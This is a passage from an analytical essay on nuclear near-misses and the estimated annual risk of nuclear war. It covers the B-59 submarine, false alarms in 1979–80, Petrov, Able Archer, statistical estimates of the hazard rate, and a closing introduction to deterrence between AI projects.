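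The witnesses' accounts differ. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept unit, told the journalist Mozgovoi (2002), in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, that Savitsky had his outburst before the submarine surfaced. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface. Ketov was not on B-59, and Orlov was not on the tower. Arkhipov was on the tower, but he never mentioned his own role, and he described the emergency dive as something that could have happened. He added that once they were under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at them or past them.

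It is uncertain how close Savitsky came to firing, and whether Kennedy would have answered the loss of some warships with a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. Still, this seems to be the most dangerous of the well-documented cases. According to Bunn, Kennedy guessed that the chance of nuclear war in the crisis was one in three, though his aide Theodore Sorensen remembered the guess as between one in three and even. Kennedy made it without knowing about B-59, because the submarine commanders kept the incident secret for decades.

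### Phantom missiles over North America

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attack, showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. According to documents later released by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

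Software that simulated a Soviet attack had moved from a test into the live warning display, and nobody could explain how. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. After four months of investigation, Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, told the head of the Air Force that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

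The warning center checked with its radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and the alert ended. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that officers were skeptical from the beginning because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm. Such early skepticism is hard to reconcile with NORAD's conclusion after eight minutes. The radar check looks like the better explanation for why the alert ended, and it would also have worked when relations were tense, as long as nobody was testing a missile at the time.

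The next failure came at 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980. Screens at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching and, soon afterwards, 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. A faulty 46-cent chip had caused the alarm. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The false alarm therefore came from a safety check, which is broadly consistent with Sagan's point about extra safeguards.

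Officers soon realized that something was wrong, because the sensors showed nothing and the command posts' screens displayed different numbers. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer at the Pentagon then called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Standard procedure for such a conference included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for takeoff, and the plane took off after NORAD had already confirmed that nothing was happening. NORAD installed a fix, but the fix failed to catch the same error three days later, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

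In one famous story from these months, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association dates it to June 3, 1980. The June date fits better because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

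In a memorandum headed *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that the situation was very serious and that the failures had weakened his confidence in the computers. He trusted the "human safeguards", which had worked well, but wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms did not lead someone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war. However, they worried about whether the controllers, who had handled false data well, could have handled a real attack if false data had come first.

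Neither side could be sure how its precautions looked to the other. After the November alarm, Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American crews preparing for takeoff and raise their own alert, which the Americans would then see. A defense official could only say he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's.

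### Autumn 1983

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. On September 26, the Soviet satellite warning system, which had only recently entered service, reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the Soviet satellites, unlike the American ones, looked for missiles at the edge of the Earth, against the blackness of space. That night the system apparently mistook sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

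The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. According to Kimball, he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. But the radars could not have detected real missiles until several minutes after he made his decision, so the lack of confirmation was only weak evidence of a false alarm.

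In terms of the earlier calculation, Petrov used the small number of missiles reported as a second sensor. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, and most malfunctions look about that small, then the chance that the alarm is real drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Petrov was right, but making his reasoning a written rule would be dangerous, because an enemy who knew the rule could open with a few missiles aimed at Moscow's leaders and commanders.

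Petrov did not control any weapons, and his superiors and the general secretary would still have had to decide whether to launch. He kept a false report from reaching them at a bad time, which was important but does not show that he alone prevented a nuclear war, as is popularly claimed.

Six weeks later, from November 7 to 11, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. The story that Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack comes mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. An American intelligence board took the danger seriously in a 1990 report, which became public in 2015. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that the United States may have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on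 a hair trigger".

Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, disputes the story using documents from East German, Czechoslovak and other Eastern archives. NATO ran the exercise every year, and East German officers knew much of the script beforehand. The Czechoslovak military intelligence report covered it in little more than a page. Soviet officers listened to the channels NATO would use to release nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognize a real order. The Politburo, which would have had to approve a preemptive strike, met on November 15 and discussed only domestic business.

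He also discusses RYaN, a Soviet project to detect preparations for a surprise attack, which Gordievsky had described as the source of the alarm. A computer was meant to combine hundreds of signs, including full parking lots at government buildings, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. In 1983 RYaN was still a research project, and its list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986. Many of the officials who were supposed to use it distrusted it, and one remarked that American computers regularly mistook flocks of geese for Soviet missiles.

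The National Security Archive (2018) had earlier published Soviet documents that support the opposite view. In a secret 1981 speech, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Other documents show that some senior people in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo were afraid in 1983 that NATO might attack under cover of an exercise.

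Both can be right, because a government can fear an attack in general without believing that one is coming this week. Miles has the stronger argument about the exercise itself. Nobody has produced a document showing that Soviet leaders considered striking first in November 1983, though the KGB's central archives remain closed and might still contain one. But the general fear mattered, because if Petrov's satellites had given their false alarm during the exercise, his superiors would already have thought an attack more likely and had less reason to accept his judgment.

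### A research rocket and a four-day war

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message did not reach the radar crews. The rocket looked to them like a missile from an American submarine, possibly one meant to blind Russian radars with a high-altitude explosion before a larger attack. It was the first known time that a Russian president's nuclear briefcase was activated in response to a warning. Within minutes, the radars showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

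The radars had correctly detected a real rocket, so a more reliable computer would not have helped. Boris Yeltsin could wait because relations with the United States were good and a single missile made no sense as an attack. His situation corresponds to the top row of the table.

India and Pakistan were probably much further down the table in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, India struck targets in Pakistan on May 7, and the two countries fought until a ceasefire on May 10. Bunn calls this the first large-scale aerial combat, with missile and drone strikes, between nuclear-armed states. Bunn also notes that some of India's targets probably served both conventional and nuclear forces, and that strikes on such bases or command posts can look like the start of an attack on the nuclear arsenal.

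There is no public evidence of a false nuclear warning during the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, and Bunn observes that the two countries have managed to end their recent crises. But they had little room for a mistake. A missile can cross from one country to the other in a few minutes, and nobody can tell whether its warhead is nuclear while it is in flight. In March 2022 an Indian crew accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometers into Pakistan. Nobody was hurt and Pakistan did not respond, but India took two days to explain the launch publicly. If such a missile had arrived during the 2025 fighting, Pakistani officers would have had no reason to assume it was an accident.

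### Luck or good management?

Sagan began his research on nuclear safety with two theories about organizations that run dangerous technologies. *High reliability organizations* (2019) recounts that supporters of one theory believe a well-designed organization can make up for its members' weaknesses through backups, training and learning from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued instead that in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, small failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody planned for, causing what he called normal accidents.

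Sagan tested both theories on the American arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified archives. He found a history of close calls that he thought Perrow's theory explained better. He argued that officials blamed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 on a cheap chip or a wrong tape and so avoided asking whether the system was badly designed. If one of these alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation between the two countries, commanders might have launched bombers or done worse.

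Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort*, a study of cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used, concludes that the world has been lucky. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that officials and scholars are too confident that people can control nuclear crises, partly because they have drawn the wrong lessons from past ones. He also rejects the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution.

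In *"On the brink"—really?*, Tertrais (2017) reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful. In his judgment, none of the incidents came very close to nuclear use.

Tertrais and Sagan disagree partly about how to describe the same facts. When a check catches an error, Tertrais credits the check, while Sagan asks how the error got that far. A fairer test is whether the outcome would have been the same with other people on duty or in worse circumstances.

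The June 1980 false alarm clearly supports Tertrais. Several command posts noticed independently that the data made no sense, and almost any trained crew would have done the same. Able Archer also supports him, because the Eastern archives contain little evidence of the danger that Western writers took for granted for decades. The November 1979 false alarm supports him less well. The radar check worked, but NORAD had by then concluded that the attack was real, and the investigators never found out exactly what had gone wrong. The repeated failure on June 6, 1980 is also what Sagan would expect of an organization that fixes parts without fixing the design.

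The B-59 incident fails the test because Arkhipov was on only one of the four submarines and, if Ketov's account is right, the outcome depended partly on who was standing on a staircase. Petrov's case falls in between. Another officer might have passed the warning on, but other people and other sensors could still have stopped it. The Norwegian rocket incident was an organizational failure at a time when such a failure did little harm.

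Tertrais is therefore right about most of the incidents, and Sagan about the worst one. That does not settle which of them is right about the danger, because one case like B-59 can outweigh a dozen harmless alarms. Nobody outside the Soviet Navy knew about B-59 for decades, and other cases like it may still be secret. (Turning near-misses into a yearly probability raises further problems.)

### Doubt, delay and disobedience

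In three near-misses, the safeguard was that a person with some authority was allowed to doubt what he saw. Arkhipov was the brigade's chief of staff and had every right to object. Petrov's job was to judge whether a warning was real. In 1983 Leonard Perroots, the senior American air intelligence officer in Europe, saw Warsaw Pact forces raise their alert and used his discretion to advise against raising the American alert to match. Chatham House says that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol, but disobedience was rare in these cases.

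Delay mattered at least as much as doubt. Brzezinski waited for a third call, and Yeltsin waited for radar data. An accident delayed Savitsky long enough for Arkhipov to reach him. If any of them had had half as much time, doubt alone might not have prevented a nuclear attack.

An automated system could keep some of this. The base-rate calculation takes a few lines of code, and a program that applied it would not have sent bomber crews to their aircraft in June 1980, when no sensor had detected a launch. A machine also would not panic, as Savitsky seems to have done, or forget to check what kind of missile was under a wing. People caused several of these incidents, and a fair comparison should count those as well as the ones people stopped.

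But a program's doubts are limited to those its designers thought of. Petrov distrusted the satellites because they were new, and Arkhipov understood that the people shooting past him were trying to get his attention. Copies of one program also tend to share their mistakes. If a launch requires two officers to be fooled, and each has a 10% chance of it, independently, both will be fooled 1% of the time. Two copies of the same program that see the same data will be fooled together 10% of the time. Different programs would help, provided that their designers had not trained them on the same examples. (How AI models behave in simulated crises is a separate question.)

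Builders of automatic retaliation also want to remove an enemy's hope that a person will hesitate, but in the simple game of attack and retaliation, a 1% chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attacker. Suppose a human commander would retaliate after 70% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms, and a machine after 99.9% and 10%. The machine adds almost nothing to deterrence and makes a false alarm ten times as likely to start a war. It makes sense only if an attack could leave nobody able to give the order. The Soviet designers of Perimeter feared such an attack, and they still kept a few officers in the bunker.

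According to Bunn, all the nuclear states have committed to keeping humans in control of launch decisions, but AI will change the information those people use to decide. In June 1980, according to Brown's memorandum, the officers' display boards showed the computers' missile counts next to the readings from the satellites and radars, so the officers could see that the two did not match. An officer who receives only an AI's summary of the same data would be much less likely to notice a mismatch.

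## What decades without nuclear war show about the risk

A near-miss shows how a nuclear war could have started, but not how often to expect one. That depends on the hazard rate, the probability per year that someone carries out the threat, given that nobody has done so yet. The simplest evidence of this rate is the number of years without a nuclear attack.

### Counting quiet years

It isn't obvious when to start counting the years without nuclear war. The last nuclear attack was in August 1945, but the United States had no nuclear rival until the first Soviet test in August 1949. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the engineer Hellman starts the era of deterrence in 1955. If deterrence requires both sides to have arsenals that can survive a first strike, the count should probably start in the 1960s.

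Suppose the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, and call it *h*. The chance of *n* years in a row without one is then (1 − *h*)^*n*. If *h* is 1%, the chance of 77 such years is 46%, so we cannot rule out that rate from the record since 1949. If *h* is 3.8%, the chance is only 5%, and statisticians conventionally reject rates higher than this. This upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, which gives 3.9% for 77 years.

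The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a rule for making a single best estimate. After *n* years without an event, it puts the chance of one in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2).

| Start of the count | Quiet years by 2026 | Upper bound (3/*n*) | Laplace's estimate | Chance of this much quiet at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945, last nuclear attack | 81 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 44% |
| 1949, first Soviet test | 77 | 3.9% | 1.3% | 46% |
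| 1955, Hellman's choice | 71 | 4.2% | 1.4% | 49% |
| 1965, secure retaliation on both sides | 61 | 4.9% | 1.6% | 54% |

Moving the start of the count by twenty years changes the estimates modestly, but a person's starting beliefs matter more. Laplace's rule begins by treating every annual probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so it gives even odds that the risk is above 50% a year. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on very low and very high probabilities. After 77 quiet years it gives an annual risk of 0.6%, half of Laplace's figure.

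The record refutes C. P. Snow's expectation of nuclear war within a decade. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of 77 years without nuclear war would have been about 1 in 3,300. But the record is only weak evidence for an annual risk of 0.1% over one of 1%, because the chance of 77 such years is 93% at the lower rate and 46% at the higher. Someone who thought those two rates equally likely in 1949 should now favor the lower one by only two to one. Reaching twenty to one would take about 330 years without nuclear war.

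Years may also be the wrong unit for measuring how often deterrence has been tested. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably contained more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years he considered, although it was 0.13% of the time. If so, most quiet years hardly tested deterrence. If only crises as severe as Cuba count, and there has been one, Laplace's rule gives a one in three chance that the next such crisis ends in war. This happens to match Kennedy's guess about Cuba, but the rule gives that figure only because surviving one crisis provides so little evidence.

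### Near-misses as partial failures

Engineers face a similar problem with machines that have never failed. Probabilistic risk assessment breaks a disaster into a chain of steps, then estimates the probability of each step from cases in which only some of the steps happened. Hellman's example is the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal accidents before July 2000. After one crash it had the worst safety record of any airliner, because it had made so few flights. In that crash, a tire burst and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the plane went down. An analyst could have seen the danger beforehand, because Concorde tires had already been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a tank.

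Hellman puts the risk of nuclear war at about 1% a year, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3%, because he thinks 10% is too high and 0.1% too low. If the risk were 10% a year, the chance of going 66 years without nuclear war would have been about 1 in 1,000. A risk of 0.1% implies that the world could continue with present policies for about a thousand years before nuclear war became likely. He expects roughly 15 crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis in that time, and thinks at least one of them would end in nuclear war.

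The lower bound is the weak part. With one such crisis every 66 years, a rate of 0.1% a year corresponds to a 6.6% chance of war per crisis, so Hellman has to assume that these crises are more dangerous than that. The people who managed the 1962 crisis disagreed about the risk. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the chance of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100, which would mean 0.015% a year. Kennedy put it at one in three, which would mean 0.5%. Even Kennedy's guess gives only half of Hellman's 1%, and the rest has to come from lesser crises and accidents.

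Some of Hellman's estimates for single steps are also very rough. In 1999 a British general at Pristina airport in Kosovo refused an American superior's order that he thought might start a fight with Russian troops. Hellman suggests, as a first estimate, a 50% chance that the British general would have obeyed, because one of the two generals considered the risk worth taking. But a sample of two is hardly enough to tell a 20% chance from an 80% chance.

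*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) examines a single route in more detail, an American or Russian launch in response to a false alarm. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events that have to occur together. Usually, an alarm must become serious enough for a threat conference, then reach the country's leader, who must then decide to launch. For each kind of alarm, the model multiplies its yearly rate by the probability of every later step, then adds up the results. For instance, if there were two serious alarms a year, 2% of them reached a leader, and leaders launched in 10% of those cases, the risk would be 0.4% a year.

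The rates came from American records for 1977 to 1983, which show between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year and either none or two serious ones. Barrett and colleagues also allowed for crises like the one over Cuba, most likely occurring once in 50 years, during which leaders would accept weaker evidence of an attack. They then ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

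The median result was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%. Nine-tenths of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median drops to 0.3% and the mean to 1%. About half of the average risk comes from calm years, because there are so many more of them than tense ones.

Part of this information only restates the count of years without nuclear war. No leader has ever launched on a false alarm, and Barrett and colleagues knew of only one alarm, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, that led a leader to explicitly consider launching. For steps that have never occurred, they started from the same assumption as Laplace. With one such case and no launch, that assumption gives an average launch probability of one in three. Under the same assumption, entering fewer past false alarms into the model lowers the estimated risk by less than one would expect, because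 it also leaves less evidence that alarms are harmless.

The model assumes that Russian warning systems resemble American ones and that false alarms are as common now as in the early 1980s. It leaves out deliberate attacks and unauthorized launches, but its median is about the same as Hellman's estimate for all routes to nuclear war combined. Both estimates could be right only if false alarms account for nearly all the danger. Barrett and colleagues put more weight on ranges and trends than on specific values, and the model is probably most useful for comparing remedies. If both countries visibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check a warning, and the model's median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%.

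### What experts and forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask people who have studied the question. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, whether nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on the study's two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. The study also asked 401 members of the American public and collected the results of earlier surveys.

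| Year and group | Event | Median forecast | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 nuclear experts | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2005, 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022, 12 domain experts | At least a tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 2022, 88 superforecasters | The same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2024, 110 nuclear experts | Over ten million deaths by 2045 | 5% | about 0.25% |
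| 2024, 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | about 0.05% |
| 2024, 401 members of the public | The same | 10% | about 0.5% |

The rows cover different events. The 2005 figure is the highest partly because it includes terrorism, which most of those experts thought was the most likely source of an attack. A single nuclear strike on a battlefield would be an executed threat, but it would count in the first row and not in the last five. The 2024 figures are therefore too low as estimates of the hazard rate defined here.

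The experts also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. The middle half of the 110 experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, or from about 0.05% to 1% a year. Carnegie Endowment's pilot study *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) treats such disagreement as a rough measure of uncertainty in forecasts, which would make these forecasts extremely uncertain.

The superforecasters have a record of accuracy, which is a reason to trust them over the experts, most of whom have no such record. But they earned it on questions that have since been settled, and this one will be nearly impossible to score. If 2045 arrives without a catastrophe, an observer who began with no preference between the 5% and 1% forecasts should favor the lower one only slightly, by 0.99 to 0.95. Participants who gave low numbers also cited the absence of nuclear use since 1945, so their forecasts partly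 repeat the evidence from quiet years. Few participants lived in East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

Together, these methods make an annual risk of nuclear war between 0.05% and 2% hard to dismiss. The forecasts give lower estimates than the engineering models. The chance of war would reach 50% after about 35 years at 2% a year and after about 1,400 years at 0.05%.

### The anthropic shadow

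Some philosophers and scientists doubt that survivors can rely on their own survival as evidence. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, observe that nobody can find a catastrophe that killed everyone in their own past. Let *P* be the chance of a catastrophe over some period, and *Q* the chance that humanity survives it. Among the possible histories that still have people in them, the share that includes a catastrophe is

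*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this share is about 9%. Survivors who took 9% as the true probability would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If *Q* is zero, survivors never find a catastrophe in their past, however likely one was. The three authors call the unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow. Their main examples are asteroids and supervolcanoes, but they also list global nuclear war among the risks to human existence.

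The argument fits nuclear war poorly because such a war would probably leave survivors. A war that killed ten million people would leave more than 99% of humanity alive to remember it. With *P* still at 50% and *Q* at 90%, the underestimate shrinks from a factor of 5.5 to less than 1.06. The shadow could hide only the very worst nuclear wars, so it can't explain why no city has suffered a nuclear strike since Nagasaki.

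*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that there is no bias even when a catastrophe would leave no survivors. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on an Earth where a supervolcano may erupt before each generation, and Jill, who lives safely on Mars. Both study Earth's history and find no fatal eruption. Jill can treat this as evidence that such eruptions are rare, since frequent ones would probably have ended life on Earth by now. Thomas argues that Jack, who knows the same facts, should reach the same conclusion, even though he could not have observed a fatal eruption.

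Thomas accepts part of the opposing argument. Given that Jack exists after so many generations, his past probably contains fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But the fact that Jack exists so late is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay, also rejects the correction, though its author is very unsure.

Suppose that in 1949 two theories were equally likely: that the following decades carried a 50% risk of a war that would kill everyone, or that they carried none. Treating survival as evidence lowers the probability of the dangerous theory from one in two to one in three. Someone who says "I was bound to find myself alive" leaves it at one in two. Thomas's side, which counts survival as evidence, seems stronger, because by the opposing logic a man who had survived a hundred trigger pulls in Russian roulette could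 not conclude that the gun was probably empty.

### Is the long peace a change or a lull?

Nuclear deterrence might also have nothing to do with the absence of nuclear war, because very large wars have always been rare and irregular. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this with data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He built on Lewis Fry Richardson's proposal that wars start at random at a constant rate and that their sizes follow a power law. Under a power law, most wars are small but a few are so large that they dominate the total, and long stretches without a large one are normal.

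Clauset defined large wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated many histories in which the chance of a war being large never changed, keeping the dates of the wars and drawing their sizes at random from the historical list. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and peaceful as the one after 1940. The postwar pattern would have to last about another hundred years before the improvement became statistically convincing.

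In the same model, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century. At that rate, the chance of going 81 years without another one is 63%, so the absence of a third world war is roughly what one would expect if nuclear weapons had made no difference.

People have mistaken a temporary peace for a lasting trend before. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, quotes the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who marveled in the 1850s that Britain had been at peace for almost forty years before the war that had just begun. The review also cites Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, who found that the gaps between major conflicts are so long that a few peaceful decades have no statistical meaning.

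Other researchers do find a change. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), Fagan, Knight and colleagues used methods designed to detect shifts in data with extreme values. They found shifts around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others in the 1830s and in 1994. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites further studies that show war declining.

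Part of the disagreement is about whether to divide war deaths by world population. Doing so almost always produces a decline, because population has grown so much. Clauset counts absolute deaths because he sees little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. His choice is reasonable for studying how wars start and spread, but deaths per person better measure an individual's risk of dying in a war.

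Clauset's test also doesn't establish that nothing changed. With only five large wars after 1940, it could easily miss a real but moderate improvement, and he says it rules out only a dramatic one. He also studied all wars between states rather than only those between nuclear powers. His result removes an argument that deterrence worked, but it doesn't show that deterrence failed.

### Mueller's objection

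Even if peace between the great powers became more secure after 1945, nuclear weapons may not have been the reason. The political scientist Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that four other things would have prevented a third world war.

Several factors besides nuclear weapons discouraged another world war after 1945. People remembered the Second World War, which had killed about 50 million people, almost all of them without nuclear weapons. The only countries able to start another world war, the United States and the Soviet Union, were content because they had come out of the last one dominant in their own regions. After the First World War, by contrast, several major powers had wanted territory. Soviet ideology also favored revolution and subversion over direct conquest of the kind Hitler attempted. Finally, leaders on both sides believed that a small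 war could grow into a large one, which would have been intolerable even with conventional weapons.

Mueller particularly emphasizes American industry. Even if the Soviet army had overrun Western Europe, he argues, it could not have stopped the United States from arming behind two oceans and wearing the Soviet Union down, as it had Japan. Stalin knew how much American industry could produce, because the United States had sent him 409,526 trucks, nearly 2,000 locomotives and 16 million pairs of boots during the war against Germany.

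This argument is persuasive about a planned Soviet invasion of Western Europe, which Moscow may never have wanted, but less so about crises. Leaders who feared another long war still stumbled into dangerous confrontations over Berlin and Cuba, and American officials clearly had nuclear war in mind when they held back in 1962. Mueller's conclusion that major war among developed countries was becoming obsolete has also held up only in part. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, though far smaller than the Second World War, became a long and open war of conquest by a large industrial state.

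Mueller's objection matters for the argument from precedent even if he is only partly right. The hazard rate is roughly the number of occasions each year on which someone is tempted to defy a threat, multiplied by the chance that such an occasion ends with the threat being carried out. Decades without nuclear war limit only the product. A rate of 1% a year could mean one serious temptation every ten years with a 10% chance of disaster each time, or one every hundred years with disaster every time. If he is right, the superpowers were seldom tempted, so the absence of nuclear war shows little about how well nuclear threats deter an enemy who badly wants what they forbid. Other parties might lack the contentment and the memories that he says restrained the superpowers.

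### A thousand years and more

A small annual risk adds up to a large one over enough years, a point Bunn makes about a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of nuclear war. If the annual risk stays constant, the chance of avoiding nuclear war falls over time as follows:

| Hazard rate per year | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
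| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The nuclear record cannot show that the rate is low enough for such periods. By the 3/*n* rule, establishing a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 quiet years, and below 0.001% takes 300,000. Modest reforms would not lower the rate enough, either. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought six policies, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would together halve the risk of catastrophe. At a constant rate, that would double the expected wait, for example from 400 years to 800.

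Uncertainty about the rate makes the outlook somewhat better than an average rate suggests. If the risk were a constant 1.3% a year, the chance of another thousand years without nuclear war would be about 3 in a million. But 1.3% is only an estimate from Laplace's rule, and the true rate could be much lower. Allowing for this, the chance of *m* more years without nuclear war after the first 77 is 78/(78 + *m*), which is 7% for a thousand years and 0.8% for ten thousand. Nearly all of that 7% comes from the possibility that the annual risk was very small all along.

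More parties mean more pairs that can threaten each other. *k* parties form *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten parties form 45 and a hundred form 4,950. If each pair has a hazard rate of 0.01% a year and the pairs are independent, the chance that at least one threat is executed in a given year is about 0.45% for ten parties and 39% for a hundred.

The nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, but the risk differs between them. Britain and France, for example, hardly threaten each other. Failures may also not be independent. If a single cause, such as a flaw in shared software, made all 45 pairs fail at once, the total risk could be as low as 0.01% a year, but that one failure would destroy everybody. If a war between two parties drew in the others, the total risk would stay near 0.45% a year and each failure would be far worse. With many separate civilizations, the amount each executed threat destroys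 also matters. In MacAskill's calculation, the value of the future depends on the share of resources that goes to executed threats, and one executed threat among a million civilizations might account for a tiny share.

A threat has a chance of never being executed only if its yearly hazard rate, *h*, falls over time. The chance of surviving a series of years is the product of (1 − *h*) for each year, which is at most e^(−*H*), where *H* is the sum of the yearly rates. The chance of survival therefore goes to zero if *H* grows without limit, but stays above zero if *H* is finite and no single year is certain to bring disaster.

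| Hazard rate, starting at about 1% a year | Chance of no execution in 1,000 years | In 10,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 0.004% | practically zero | zero |
| Falls as 1/(100 + *t*) in year *t* | 9% | 1% | zero |
| Halves every century | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Halves every decade | 86% | 86% | 86% |

The second row shows that a falling rate is not always enough. After 900 years the rate is down to 0.1% and still falling, but the yearly risks still add up to infinity. This case is realistic, because the rate falls in roughly this way if the gaps between conflicts follow a power law, a possibility that *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* examines. Laplace's estimate, 1/(*n* + 2), falls in the same way, but because the observer learns from each quiet year. The danger itself may not have changed.

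In the last two rows, most of the danger comes early. If the rate halves every century, half of the total risk falls in the first hundred years and nearly all of it in the first thousand. The rate also has to keep falling. A permanent risk of one in a million a year, perhaps from accidents that nobody can eliminate, would reduce the chance of survival to 50% after about 690,000 years. Dismantling the threat would bring the rate to zero, provided nobody rebuilt it.

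The far future may be finite, in which case the yearly risks only have to add up to a small total over that time. For a 90% chance of avoiding nuclear war for a billion years, the risk would have to average about one in ten billion a year. Nobody knows whether the yearly risk has been falling. No crisis since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 has been as severe, which is some evidence that it has, but the number of nuclear states has more than doubled since then.

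## Deterrence between AI projects and between AI decision-makers

The risks estimated so far all come from human leaders threatening one another with nuclear weapons. Under a 2025 proposal, human leaders would threaten each other's AI projects instead. In a 2026 experiment, AI language models took the leaders' place, but the weapons were still nuclear. Comparing both cases with the nuclear record helps show which parts of that record depended on the weapons and which on the people.

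### Sabotage instead of retaliation

Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers would try to stop a rival from becoming the only state to have it, and that a state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would face preventive sabotage. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutually assured destruction.

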